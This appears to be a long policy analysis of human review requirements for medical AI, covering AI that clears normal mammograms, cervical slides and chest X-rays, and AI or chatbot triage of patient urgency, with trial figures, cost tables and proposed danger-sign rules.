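Reviewers whose employer gains from the AI's decisions may be slow to find fault with them. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to reimburse one patient for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor found the test medically necessary. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. This is weak evidence because it concerns one patient, and none of the trials compared independent reviewers with a vendor's own. Still, the incentive is clear enough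 to justify outside checks where a company's own physicians review its AI's decisions, as is probably the case in Utah's Doctronic pilot.

Reviewers must also be able to change a decision to stop an error they recognise. If *a* is the share of recognised errors that reviewers correct, the formula becomes $S = q \times d \times a$. In the opening example, reviewers of the riskiest 20% would stop 36 errors instead of 72 if they needed a manager's consent and got it half the time. Auditors can also test this with planted errors if they record both whether the reviewer objected and whether the objection would have stopped the decision.

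### What to require besides a percentage

A rule on review coverage should also require a minimum detection rate, measured with planted errors. Suppose a benefits office must review every decision to stop a payment before it takes effect, and an outside auditor plants 100 errors each quarter. The office fails if its reviewers catch fewer than 70. A team with a true detection rate of 80% would fail less than 1% of the time, while a team with a rate of 60% would fail about 97% of the time. The auditor should also check a sample of the reviewers' reversals, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting nearly everything.

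If a team fails, the rule should require the office to reduce each reviewer's caseload, use better-qualified reviewers or let the AI handle fewer kinds of decision until the team passes, rather than have the same staff review more cases. He et al. similarly advise companies to set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

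The rule needs to include some conditions from the start, because an operator could otherwise pass the test and still undermine review between audits. Reviewers need access to the full file, a caseload based on how long such files take to read, and authority to reverse the decision without anyone's consent. Their pay should not depend on speed or on how often they agree with the AI. The operator should record the time spent on each case and publish the detection rate beside the coverage figure, so that people don't mistake 100% coverage at 1.2 seconds per case for careful review.

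## Review requirements for AI that clears low-risk scans and tests

Most people who have a screening test are healthy, so the staff who read scans and slides spend most of their time looking at normal ones. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and they find about five cancers per 1,000 women. Readers easily miss abnormal cases when they are this rare. Some programmes therefore have AI score each image for risk, and images in the lowest-risk group get one reader or none instead of two. The cut-off works like the confidence thresholds described earlier, but if the AI wrongly clears an image, a patient with cancer gets a normal result.

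### One reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. That is about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so roughly 88 of every 100 women had one reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no fall in detection and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

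To see how many cancers screening misses, researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening is due. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 cancers and 93. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the researchers narrowly met their goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, credits AI with a 12% reduction, which the trial did not establish.

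Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment of tumours that would never have done harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the first is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but finding harmless tumours would raise it too.

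Review coverage was 100% in both groups, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A law requiring a person to review every scan would therefore allow either arrangement, although double reading takes nearly twice as much work. A single reader's judgment also matters more, because radiologists often defer to AI suggestions, and nobody else will see the image if she defers to a low AI score.

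A software update can change which women get two readers, even if the rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about 13 of every 100 of these cancers would have had only one reader with the older version, compared with six or seven with the newer one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, some of which were probably not visible at screening.

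AI can also be an extra reader. In an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This lets AI catch cancers that the radiologists miss while both radiologists still check every mammogram, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

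### No reader for up to a quarter of slides

Since 1998, laboratories in the United States have been able to leave some cervical slides unread by using a machine originally called AutoPap and now called FocalPoint. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2009) explain in *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* that the machine scans each slide, scores individual cells and groups of cells, and combines these scores into one from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a significant abnormality. Laboratories can report the lowest-scoring slides as negative and file them without anyone looking at them.

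The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved NeoPath's AutoPap Pap smear analyzer in 1995 for rechecking slides that staff had already read as negative. When NeoPath asked for permission to skip human reading of some slides, the FDA's advisers refused in September 1996. NeoPath returned with prospective data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The advisers then backed approval 8–0, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

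The approval statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, lets the machine exempt up to 25% of successfully processed slides from human review. The machine must also select at least 15% for a second manual review, and it is not intended for slides that the laboratory considers high risk. In a batch of 10,000 successfully processed slides, people read at least 7,500, including at least 1,500 that they read twice. Pantanowitz and colleagues describe the 15% as a share of the negative slides, but either way it is more than the 10% that US rules require.

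The second reviews don't seem to include the unread slides, since a slide needs a first manual review before it can have a second. These reviews can therefore reveal mistakes by laboratory staff, but not abnormal slides that the machine wrongly cleared.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested what a laboratory would miss by leaving those slides unread. Staff in the Manchester trial also read the slides by hand. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides contained 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer). A random 22% of slides would have contained about 22% of the cases. The share missed fell below 1% when the researchers counted only routine screening samples, which supports the FDA's exclusion of high-risk slides.

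The machines were less useful for helping staff read slides. Staff who used FocalPoint or a rival system found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than staff who read slides by hand. In most of the missed cases, the machine had directed them to the abnormality but they failed to recognise it. Kitchener and colleagues therefore advised against automation-assisted reading, but considered "no further review" reliable enough to save staff time, even if laboratories kept a quick manual check for quality control. The UK National Health Service (NHS) screening programme later approved "no further review", according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*.

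### No reader for confident normals

Some software goes further and writes the final report on any chest X-ray it classifies as normal with high confidence. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification for this since March 2022. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a vendor listing, it signs off normal X-rays of adults without a radiologist and sends all others to the radiologists' worklist. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on past X-rays from that hospital to estimate how many it could clear, and expects it to handle 15–40% of daily reporting.

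Early research focused on hospital patients. In 2023, the Danish researcher Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen region. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. In a later study, Plesner estimated that AI could report more than half of normal chest X-rays, or over 20% of all chest X-rays, with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. He wanted a prospective test before hospitals widely adopted AI for this purpose, according to RSNA's *Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays*.

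A 2026 review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found that the share of X-rays cleared by AI ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies and averaged 42.3%. It recommends 54.8%, the share in a study of over half a million real cases, as a practical benchmark. That figure can't apply everywhere, because in some settings fewer X-rays are normal. When Oxipit (2022) tested ChestLink on 9,579 primary care X-rays from Oulu, Finland, radiologists considered 4,644 (48%) normal after a consensus reading. Software that cleared 54.8% of those X-rays would have to clear hundreds of abnormal ones.

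The review puts the AI systems' average sensitivity at 97.8%, so they would clear about two of every 100 abnormal X-rays. It reports 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. These figures come from different studies, and the radiologists may have read harder X-rays, so they don't prove that AI misses fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists do.

It also matters what the AI is compared with. A UK team compared ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. This kind of comparison is easy to do, but, as in the Utah pilots, it can miss errors that the AI and the clinicians both make. A new panel of radiologists can find some of these errors. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial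 at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI assessed new patients' X-rays but its results didn't affect their care. This let researchers see what the AI would have cleared without putting anyone at risk.

Breast screening may be the next area where AI clears normal scans on its own. In September 2026, the German company Vara received European certification for AI that reports normal breast screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. The certification reportedly covers 32 countries. The MASAI trial provides little support for this step, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

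| | MASAI mammograms | FocalPoint slides | Autonomous chest X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people still read | Every mammogram, at least once | At least 75% of slides | Every X-ray not confidently normal |
| Share with less reading or none | Roughly 88% have one reader, not two | Up to 25% have none | 42.3% have none, on average across studies |
| Missed disease | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with double reading | 3.1% of detected CIN2+ in the unread slides | About 2.2% of abnormal X-rays |
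| Main safeguard | Two readers for the highest scores | A cap, and no high-risk slides | A high confidence threshold, set after a test on local X-rays |

### Why a missed cancer is only partly reversible

The harm from a missed cancer is only partly reversible. If AI wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, her next screening may reveal the tumour, but it will have had time to grow. Sweden invites women to screening every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Some tumours cause symptoms before the next screening. These interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening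 mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that patients with interval cancers more often die or need invasive treatment than those whose cancers radiologists find at screening.

How quickly the harm becomes permanent depends on the disease. Precancerous changes in the cervix usually develop slowly, so a repeat test three years later may still catch them in time. A chest X-ray often has no scheduled repeat, so a patient with a small lung tumour may not have another until symptoms appear. A collapsed lung can become dangerous within hours.

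Decisions to clear scans are easier to review afterward than most other AI decisions, because hospitals keep the images. If a radiologist reads a cleared mammogram a week later and sees signs of cancer, the hospital can call the woman back then, instead of finding the cancer at her next screening two years later. For most cancers, review within days of clearance is therefore nearly as good as review before it. Hospitals can also run each new version of the software on images that the old version cleared, and have radiologists read any that the new version flags.

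Counting interval cancers is a slow way to find faults in the AI. MASAI's last participants joined in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results came out more than three years later. Small programmes also have too few cases. At MASAI's rate, a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 interval cancers. If the AI got worse and that number rose by 20%, there would be about six more, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Hospitals therefore need to reread some of the images the AI cleared as well as count interval cancers.

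#### Discharging patients with skin lesions

The case for prior review is stronger when clearing an image ends the patient's care. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses images of skin lesions from patients whose doctors suspect cancer. NHS hospitals can use it to discharge people whose lesions it classes as benign. Some hospitals have had a dermatologist check these lesions before discharge, while others have used DERM without that check. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence.

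Discharged patients have no next screening round. If DERM misses a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the patient has to notice a change and go back to the doctor, possibly after being told the lesion is harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that two of every 1,000 lesions the AI clears are melanomas and that dermatologists would recognise 80% of them. At $15 per lesion, the second read would cost about $9,400 for each melanoma found, which is probably worth paying if months of delay could let the cancer spread.

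### How prevalence changes the review rate

Prevalence is the share of patients who have a disease. The same AI misses more disease where prevalence is higher, because more of the patients are ill. Suppose it finds 97.8% of serious abnormalities and clears 60% of X-rays that have none. For each 10,000 X-rays, the results would be:

| Share with a serious abnormality | X-rays cleared | Abnormalities missed | Missed per 1,000 cleared | Value of reading one cleared X-ray |
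|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,942 | 2 | 0.4 | $15 |
| 10% | 5,422 | 22 | 4.1 | $162 |
| 40% | 3,688 | 88 | 24 | $954 |

The last column uses the earlier figures of a $50,000 loss per missed case and an 80% detection rate. If a reading costs $15, reading every cleared X-ray roughly breaks even at 1% prevalence and is clearly worthwhile at 10%. A hospital might therefore leave X-rays from routine health checks unread but keep reading those from its cancer clinic.

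If every patient will have another X-ray soon enough to avoid half of the loss, reading the first one is worth only half as much. At 1% prevalence, the value falls to about $7, so reading every cleared X-ray is no longer worth the cost. At 10%, the value is still about $81. The real detection rate may also be below 80%, because an abnormality that the AI missed may also be hard for a person to see.

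Programmes where reading cleared X-rays prevents the least harm need the largest random samples to measure the AI's error rate and show that it is still working, because missed abnormalities are rarer there. Radiologists find about one missed abnormality in every 42 cleared X-rays at 40% prevalence, but only about one in every 2,700 at 1%.

A hospital can review fewer of the scans the AI clears if it tests the AI on a few hundred stored images of patients with confirmed disease. These have to include some images in which radiologists originally missed the disease, or the test will be too easy. The hospital still needs to review a smaller random sample of cleared scans to catch new problems, such as poor images from a newly installed scanner.

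Evidence from one population can also become outdated when a programme changes whom it tests. In MAVARIC, about 1.5% of women had CIN2+. At the trial's miss rate, about one in 470 unread slides would contain a missed case. According to the IBMS, the UK's professional body for biomedical scientists, staff now examine cervical cells only if a sample tests positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. If 15% of these women had CIN2+, and the machine cleared the same shares of slides and cases as before, about one in 47 unread slides would contain a missed case. The 15% is invented, but missed cases would certainly make up a larger share of unread slides in this group. A laboratory should therefore retest a machine on HPV-positive samples before leaving any of them unread.

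### What the AI replaces

Removing one of two readers is a much smaller change than removing the only reader. With the software version used in MASAI, about 13 of every 100 cancers found at screening were on mammograms that scored below 10. If one radiologist finds 90% of the cancers two would find together, having a single reader for those mammograms would miss about one of the 13, while leaving them unread would miss all 13. A developer of autonomous software would choose a lower cut-off so that it cleared fewer cancers, but no reader would find the ones it did clear.

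Human readers miss disease too. In the German screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram, only about 70% of cancers were found, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Regulators can't reasonably require AI to miss nothing. A better test is whether AI and the remaining readers together miss more serious disease than the arrangement they replace. This test is demanding in a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray the same day, and easier to pass where X-rays wait for weeks.

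### The dispute over unread normals

The UK has the second problem. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* puts the country's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Some of these patients presumably have cancer, and radiologists would reach them sooner if they didn't have to report the normal X-rays first. Radiologists may also stay more alert with fewer normal images to read. In the 10% row of the table, the share of abnormal X-rays among those they read would rise from 10% to about 21%.

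AJMC (2026) quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author on the MASAI results, as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of New York's public hospital system went further in April 2026, saying that he would replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted and that he considers AI better than people at spotting breast cancers. MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show that AI would do as well alone.

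The main argument against letting AI clear normal scans without a radiologist reading them is that the AI may make the same mistake many times before anyone notices. A tired radiologist occasionally misses a tumour, but faulty software could miss every tumour that looks a certain way at every hospital that uses it. The software also checks for a limited set of problems. ChestLink is listed as detecting 75 findings, so an X-ray showing an unusual disease outside that set might be cleared as normal.

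Supporters of autonomous reporting in the UK propose letting a patient's doctor ask a radiologist to read any X-ray the AI has cleared. A doctor would have reason to ask if the patient is coughing blood and the report says the lungs are normal, but not if the patient has early lung cancer that causes no symptoms. Rereading a random sample of cleared X-rays can catch errors in both cases, though it will miss most of them.

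A cap like FocalPoint's 25% adds protection that a confidence threshold lacks. If an update made the software overconfident, it might clear 60% of X-rays instead of 30%. With a cap of 35%, radiologists would still read the other 65%, and the hospital would notice that the software had reached its limit. But the cap has to suit the patients, because a limit that is sensible in primary care could be far too high on a ward where most people are ill.

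Sampling well is harder for a single hospital. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and has adopted ChestLink, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. If software cleared 20% of them, or 4,600 a year, it would again take about 3,000 error-free reviews to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the cleared X-rays showed a serious abnormality. That is 65% of the cleared X-rays, so the reviews would cancel most of the savings. Twenty similar hospitals using the same version could share the work and reread 150 each. They would still need to check each hospital's results separately, because a fault in one hospital's equipment could go unnoticed in the combined figures.

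## Review requirements for AI that ranks patients by urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse measures each new patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing, asks what is wrong and assigns an urgency level. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), from level I for the most critically ill to level V. A nurse working by phone can ask the same questions but can't examine the caller, and an online service usually has only what the patient types.

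Reviewers have less time to correct a triage error than a wrongly cleared scan, and a later review has less information to draw on. A nurse who rereads an online form the next morning learns only how the patient felt the night before. Under-triage, or rating patients as less urgent than they are, can kill within hours. Over-triage rarely hurts the patient who gets faster care, but it uses a bed or a doctor's time that someone sicker may need.

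### How often nurses misjudge urgency

Human triage is the natural baseline for AI triage, and it often goes wrong. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. They compared the urgency level nurses assigned to each patient with the care the patient later received. By this measure, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%.

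The 3.3% under-triage rate is low mainly because few visitors are critically ill. Nurses put 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment in level I or II, and the other 34% in a less urgent level. A rule that limits under-triage therefore has to specify which patients the percentage applies to.

These figures come from judging nurses' decisions in hindsight, and some patients got worse after triage in ways nobody could have foreseen. Sax and colleagues did not work out the best balance between the two errors. They suggest that hospitals need to know more about the harm each error does before setting acceptable levels.

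A later study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), measured some of the delays among 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. Among those with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, under-triaged patients waited about nine minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. Earlier research estimates the risk of death from one form of dissection at 0.5–2% for each hour after symptoms begin.

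Under-triage made almost no difference for patients with a severe type of heart attack. Staff ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) within about five minutes for most of them, whatever their triage level, because nurses at these hospitals follow a rapid-ECG protocol. A fixed rule for one danger sign can therefore protect patients even when their urgency rating is wrong.

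### How chatbots handle emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can advise people how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend offered reassurance. Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. For non-urgent cases, 64.8% of responses recommended more urgent care than needed, mostly a routine appointment and never an emergency department visit.

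The 51.6% figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none. It seems to have more trouble when the danger lies in how an illness may progress than when the symptoms are already dramatic.

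Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases through six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, which required an answer of one of four letters, the models under-triaged the emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in patients' language, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter. Every free-text "error" was advice to see someone that day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. A physician who audited the answers disagreed that the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department.

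We therefore can't use 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But the rerun does not show that the free-text advice would have been safe. About 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, for example telling the patient to go to hospital if a glucose reading was above a certain level. A patient who has no meter, or who falls asleep before checking, has in effect been told to wait. Until the patient supplies the missing information, a review rule should treat a conditional answer as a decision to make the patient wait.

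Skill at diagnosis does not guarantee good triage. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, and physicians did so in 55%. But in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health sometimes recommended outpatient care even though it had identified ketoacidosis.

Reviewers can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to find its triage errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. A rule that sent only lower-confidence ratings to a reviewer would have missed all 23.

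Systems that follow fixed medical protocols can fail differently, by choosing the wrong protocol. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built a chatbot that guides patients through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*, it followed the steps correctly more than 99% of the time in simulated conversations but chose the right flowchart only about 84% of the time. A patient with chest pain on the indigestion flowchart may never be asked the question that would reveal a heart attack. Clinicians can review the conversations, and the choice of flowchart is probably the most useful thing for them to check.

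Having a nurse follow up can limit the harm when a symptom checker underestimates a patient's urgency. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies straight to hospital, while NHS 111 online, the NHS's symptom checker, missed one, a case of acute glaucoma. But it arranged for that patient to speak to a nurse, who could still correct the mistake.

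### AI advice in emergency departments

Hospitals have mostly introduced AI to advise triage nurses. In three US emergency departments, software predicts each new patient's risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and hospital admission, then recommends a level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, then decides which level to assign. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the 180 days before the software was introduced with the 180 days after. The share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The typical stay fell by 19 minutes, about 16 of which the researchers attribute to the software, and the departments saw 9.6% more patients.

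These results show faster care, but not whether all the extra low-urgency ratings were right. An earlier paper covers patient outcomes. This one is an economic analysis, and several of its authors work for the vendor. The researchers estimated that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most hospital costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. Either way, the hospital has a financial incentive to move patients through quickly, while a patient wrongly rated low-urgency bears most of the harm.

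Based on the same figures, a second check could be affordable. Nurses made about 32,300 low-urgency ratings in the 180 days after the change. Having another clinician check all of them at $15 each would cost about $485,000. That is 4% of the larger estimated gain but more than half of the smaller one.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits. The study randomly assigned 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage, the ESI or the Manchester Triage System, another standard scale. Patients in the AI group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than those in the Manchester group, and their complication rate was 4.42%, compared with 10.25%. These would be extraordinary effects for software that mainly changes the order in which doctors see patients. Other hospitals should reproduce them before anyone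 relaxes a review rule because of one study by a single author.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) were more cautious in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies. They found that AI ranks patients well by their risk of critical illness, with a pooled AUROC of 0.874 across four studies. In their scenarios, which depend on assumed thresholds, AI support led to 12–38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45–120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. That trade-off looks favourable, since nurses in the Californian study over-triaged about 2,890 of every 10,000 visits. But Ashour and El-Banna conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show that these tools are ready for routine use.

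### Services where software assigns the urgency

Some NHS general practices let software assign urgency by itself. Rapid Health's Smart Triage rates the urgency of patients' requests and books their appointments. The NHS Innovation Accelerator calls it the UK's only fully autonomous system of this kind and lists red-flag (danger-sign) detection among its features. According to Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), the software works only within clinical rules that each local service agrees.

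Clinicians control the system by setting those rules, but this does not mean they review each patient's case. iatroX's *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, a company blog post, says that the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff intervention. If that is right, people reviewed at most about 9% of the appointments before the software booked them.

An NHS-funded evaluation at one Surrey practice found that the wait for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to three and that same-day appointments fell by 69% (Griffiths, 2024, *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*). Many patients who used to get same-day appointments may not have needed them, but the number would also fall if the software labelled urgent patients as routine. To check for this, the practice could count how many patients went to hospital before their booked appointment. That wait can be long, because practices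 may offer non-urgent patients slots up to 14 days ahead, according to Digital Health News.

Two studies may provide better evidence. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for an evaluation of AI triage in the NHS. The other study, registered with ISRCTN as *AI triage in general practice*, tests whether AI that flags urgent online requests helps practice staff deal with them sooner. Staff still handle every request, but moving some patients up the queue makes others wait longer, so a patient whose emergency the AI fails to flag could be worse off than before.

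### Which triage decisions should wait for a person

Prior review suits decisions to send patients away or make them wait. A patient whom the AI would book for Thursday loses almost nothing by waiting 15 minutes for a nurse to confirm the booking. The harm from delay, which counts against prior review in the earlier loss formula, is therefore close to zero for patients who can wait. If the nurse finds an emergency, the review may save the patient's life.

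It is safer to let an upgrade to emergency take effect at once and have a nurse review it within the hour than to require a nurse's approval first. Suppose the AI upgrades 40 contacts a day, of which 14 are real emergencies. If a nurse has to approve each upgrade and takes 20 minutes, all 14 emergencies wait 20 minutes so that the service can avoid up to 26 unnecessary upgrades. The nurse may also reject a real emergency. If an upgrade sends an ambulance, the nurse can phone the patient while the ambulance is on its way and cancel it if the patient clearly doesn't need it.

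Upgrades need a limit, because too many make the emergency label useless. If a faulty update causes the AI to upgrade 300 contacts instead of 40, the 14 patients with real emergencies will be waiting among 286 others. The service could set an alarm at twice the usual hourly number of upgrades. Once it goes off, nurses would rank the upgraded patients themselves, starting with those with the most dangerous symptoms.

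When a nurse and an AI both rate a patient's urgency, an emergency department can have the nurse record a level before seeing the AI's recommendation, then use the more urgent of the two. A second clinician has to agree before anyone lowers it. This way, the AI's rating can make up for something the nurse missed without leading the nurse to drop a justified concern.

#### Danger signs

Nurses can't check every contact at a busy service, so the rule should name danger signs that always require prior review. Clinicians would have to write the full list, but the cases in these studies suggest some entries:

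- breathing trouble that a rescue inhaler has not relieved
- diabetes with nausea, unusual thirst or confusion
- chest pain or a sudden, severe headache
- sudden weakness on one side of the body
- eye pain with blurred vision
- any thought of suicide

The service should ask every patient about these signs directly and have ordinary software act on the answers. The AI should not decide whether a sign matters, because irrelevant information can change its response. In one of the cases Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, a man had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis banner linking to a suicide helpline in all 16 responses when the case contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

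A list of classic symptoms will still miss many emergencies. In the Californian study of dangerous conditions, only 48% of patients with aortic dissection had chest pain as a main complaint, and only 46% of those with a brain bleed had a headache. Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that AI triage fails patients with vague complaints, such as a woman who says she is "just off". The service could therefore review a larger random share of cases with vague complaints than of cases with specific ones, such as a sore throat.

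Before relying on a list, the operator should test it on conditions that are dangerous to miss. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) sets out an evaluation framework that includes simulations of such conditions and of rare diseases. A list that catches every heart attack but only half of dissections needs another question, even if its overall score is excellent.

#### Patients whom triage tends to underrate

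In Sax and colleagues' data on 5.3 million visits, nurses were also more likely to underrate the urgency of some groups of patients. After adjustment for other factors, the risk of under-triage was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients. It was 30% higher for people taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (another diabetes drug) than for other patients, and about 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care. An AI trained on past triage decisions could learn the same pattern.

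Medical history is a reasonable danger sign, but a weak one by itself. People taking certain diabetes drugs made 10% of all visits and 14% of the under-triaged ones, so reviewing all their visits would find only about 1.4 times as many under-triaged visits as a random sample of the same size. The service should combine history with symptoms, for example by reviewing anyone on insulin who feels faint or confused.

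Race is better used to choose which cases people review than to adjust patients' urgency rankings. Black patients were more likely to be under-triaged but also more likely to be over-triaged, so moving them all up a level would correct some under-triage and increase over-triage. Reviewing a minimum number of randomly chosen cases from each racial group would show whether the AI underrates the urgency of that group's cases, and the operator could then look for the cause.

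Another test takes very little of reviewers' time. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired real emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one in each pair later got worse, and asked AI models which to see first. They then changed one detail in the record. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that adding a stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. An operator could run the same test after every update and block any version whose rankings change when they shouldn't.

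#### Time limits and the default

When a contact includes a danger sign, a nurse should review it within 15 minutes. If no nurse is free by then, the patient should get an urgent examination in person. Relying on the AI's label instead would remove this protection at the busiest times, when mistakes are probably most common.

If a nurse hasn't reviewed a randomly chosen contact with no danger sign within an hour, the service could let the AI's label stand. A nurse would still review it later, so that the estimated error rate includes busy periods. While they wait, all patients should know which changes mean they should call an ambulance. Anyone who reports getting worse, or contacts the service again about the same problem, should go straight to a person.

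### A day's contacts

Suppose an online service's AI labels 600 contacts in a day as non-urgent, and six of them are emergencies. If the AI correctly sent another 14 emergencies to hospital, it missed six of 20, or 30%, even though 99% of its non-urgent labels were correct. That miss rate is close to the 34% of critically ill patients whom nurses rated too low in the Californian study.

Of the 600 contacts, 120 have a danger sign, including five of the six emergencies. Nurses check all 120, plus a random 10% of the other 480, before the service tells any of these patients to wait. They recognise 90% of the emergencies they see.

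| Method | Reviews | Emergencies among those reviewed, on average | Emergencies stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts with danger signs | 120 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Random 10% of the others | 48 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 168 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
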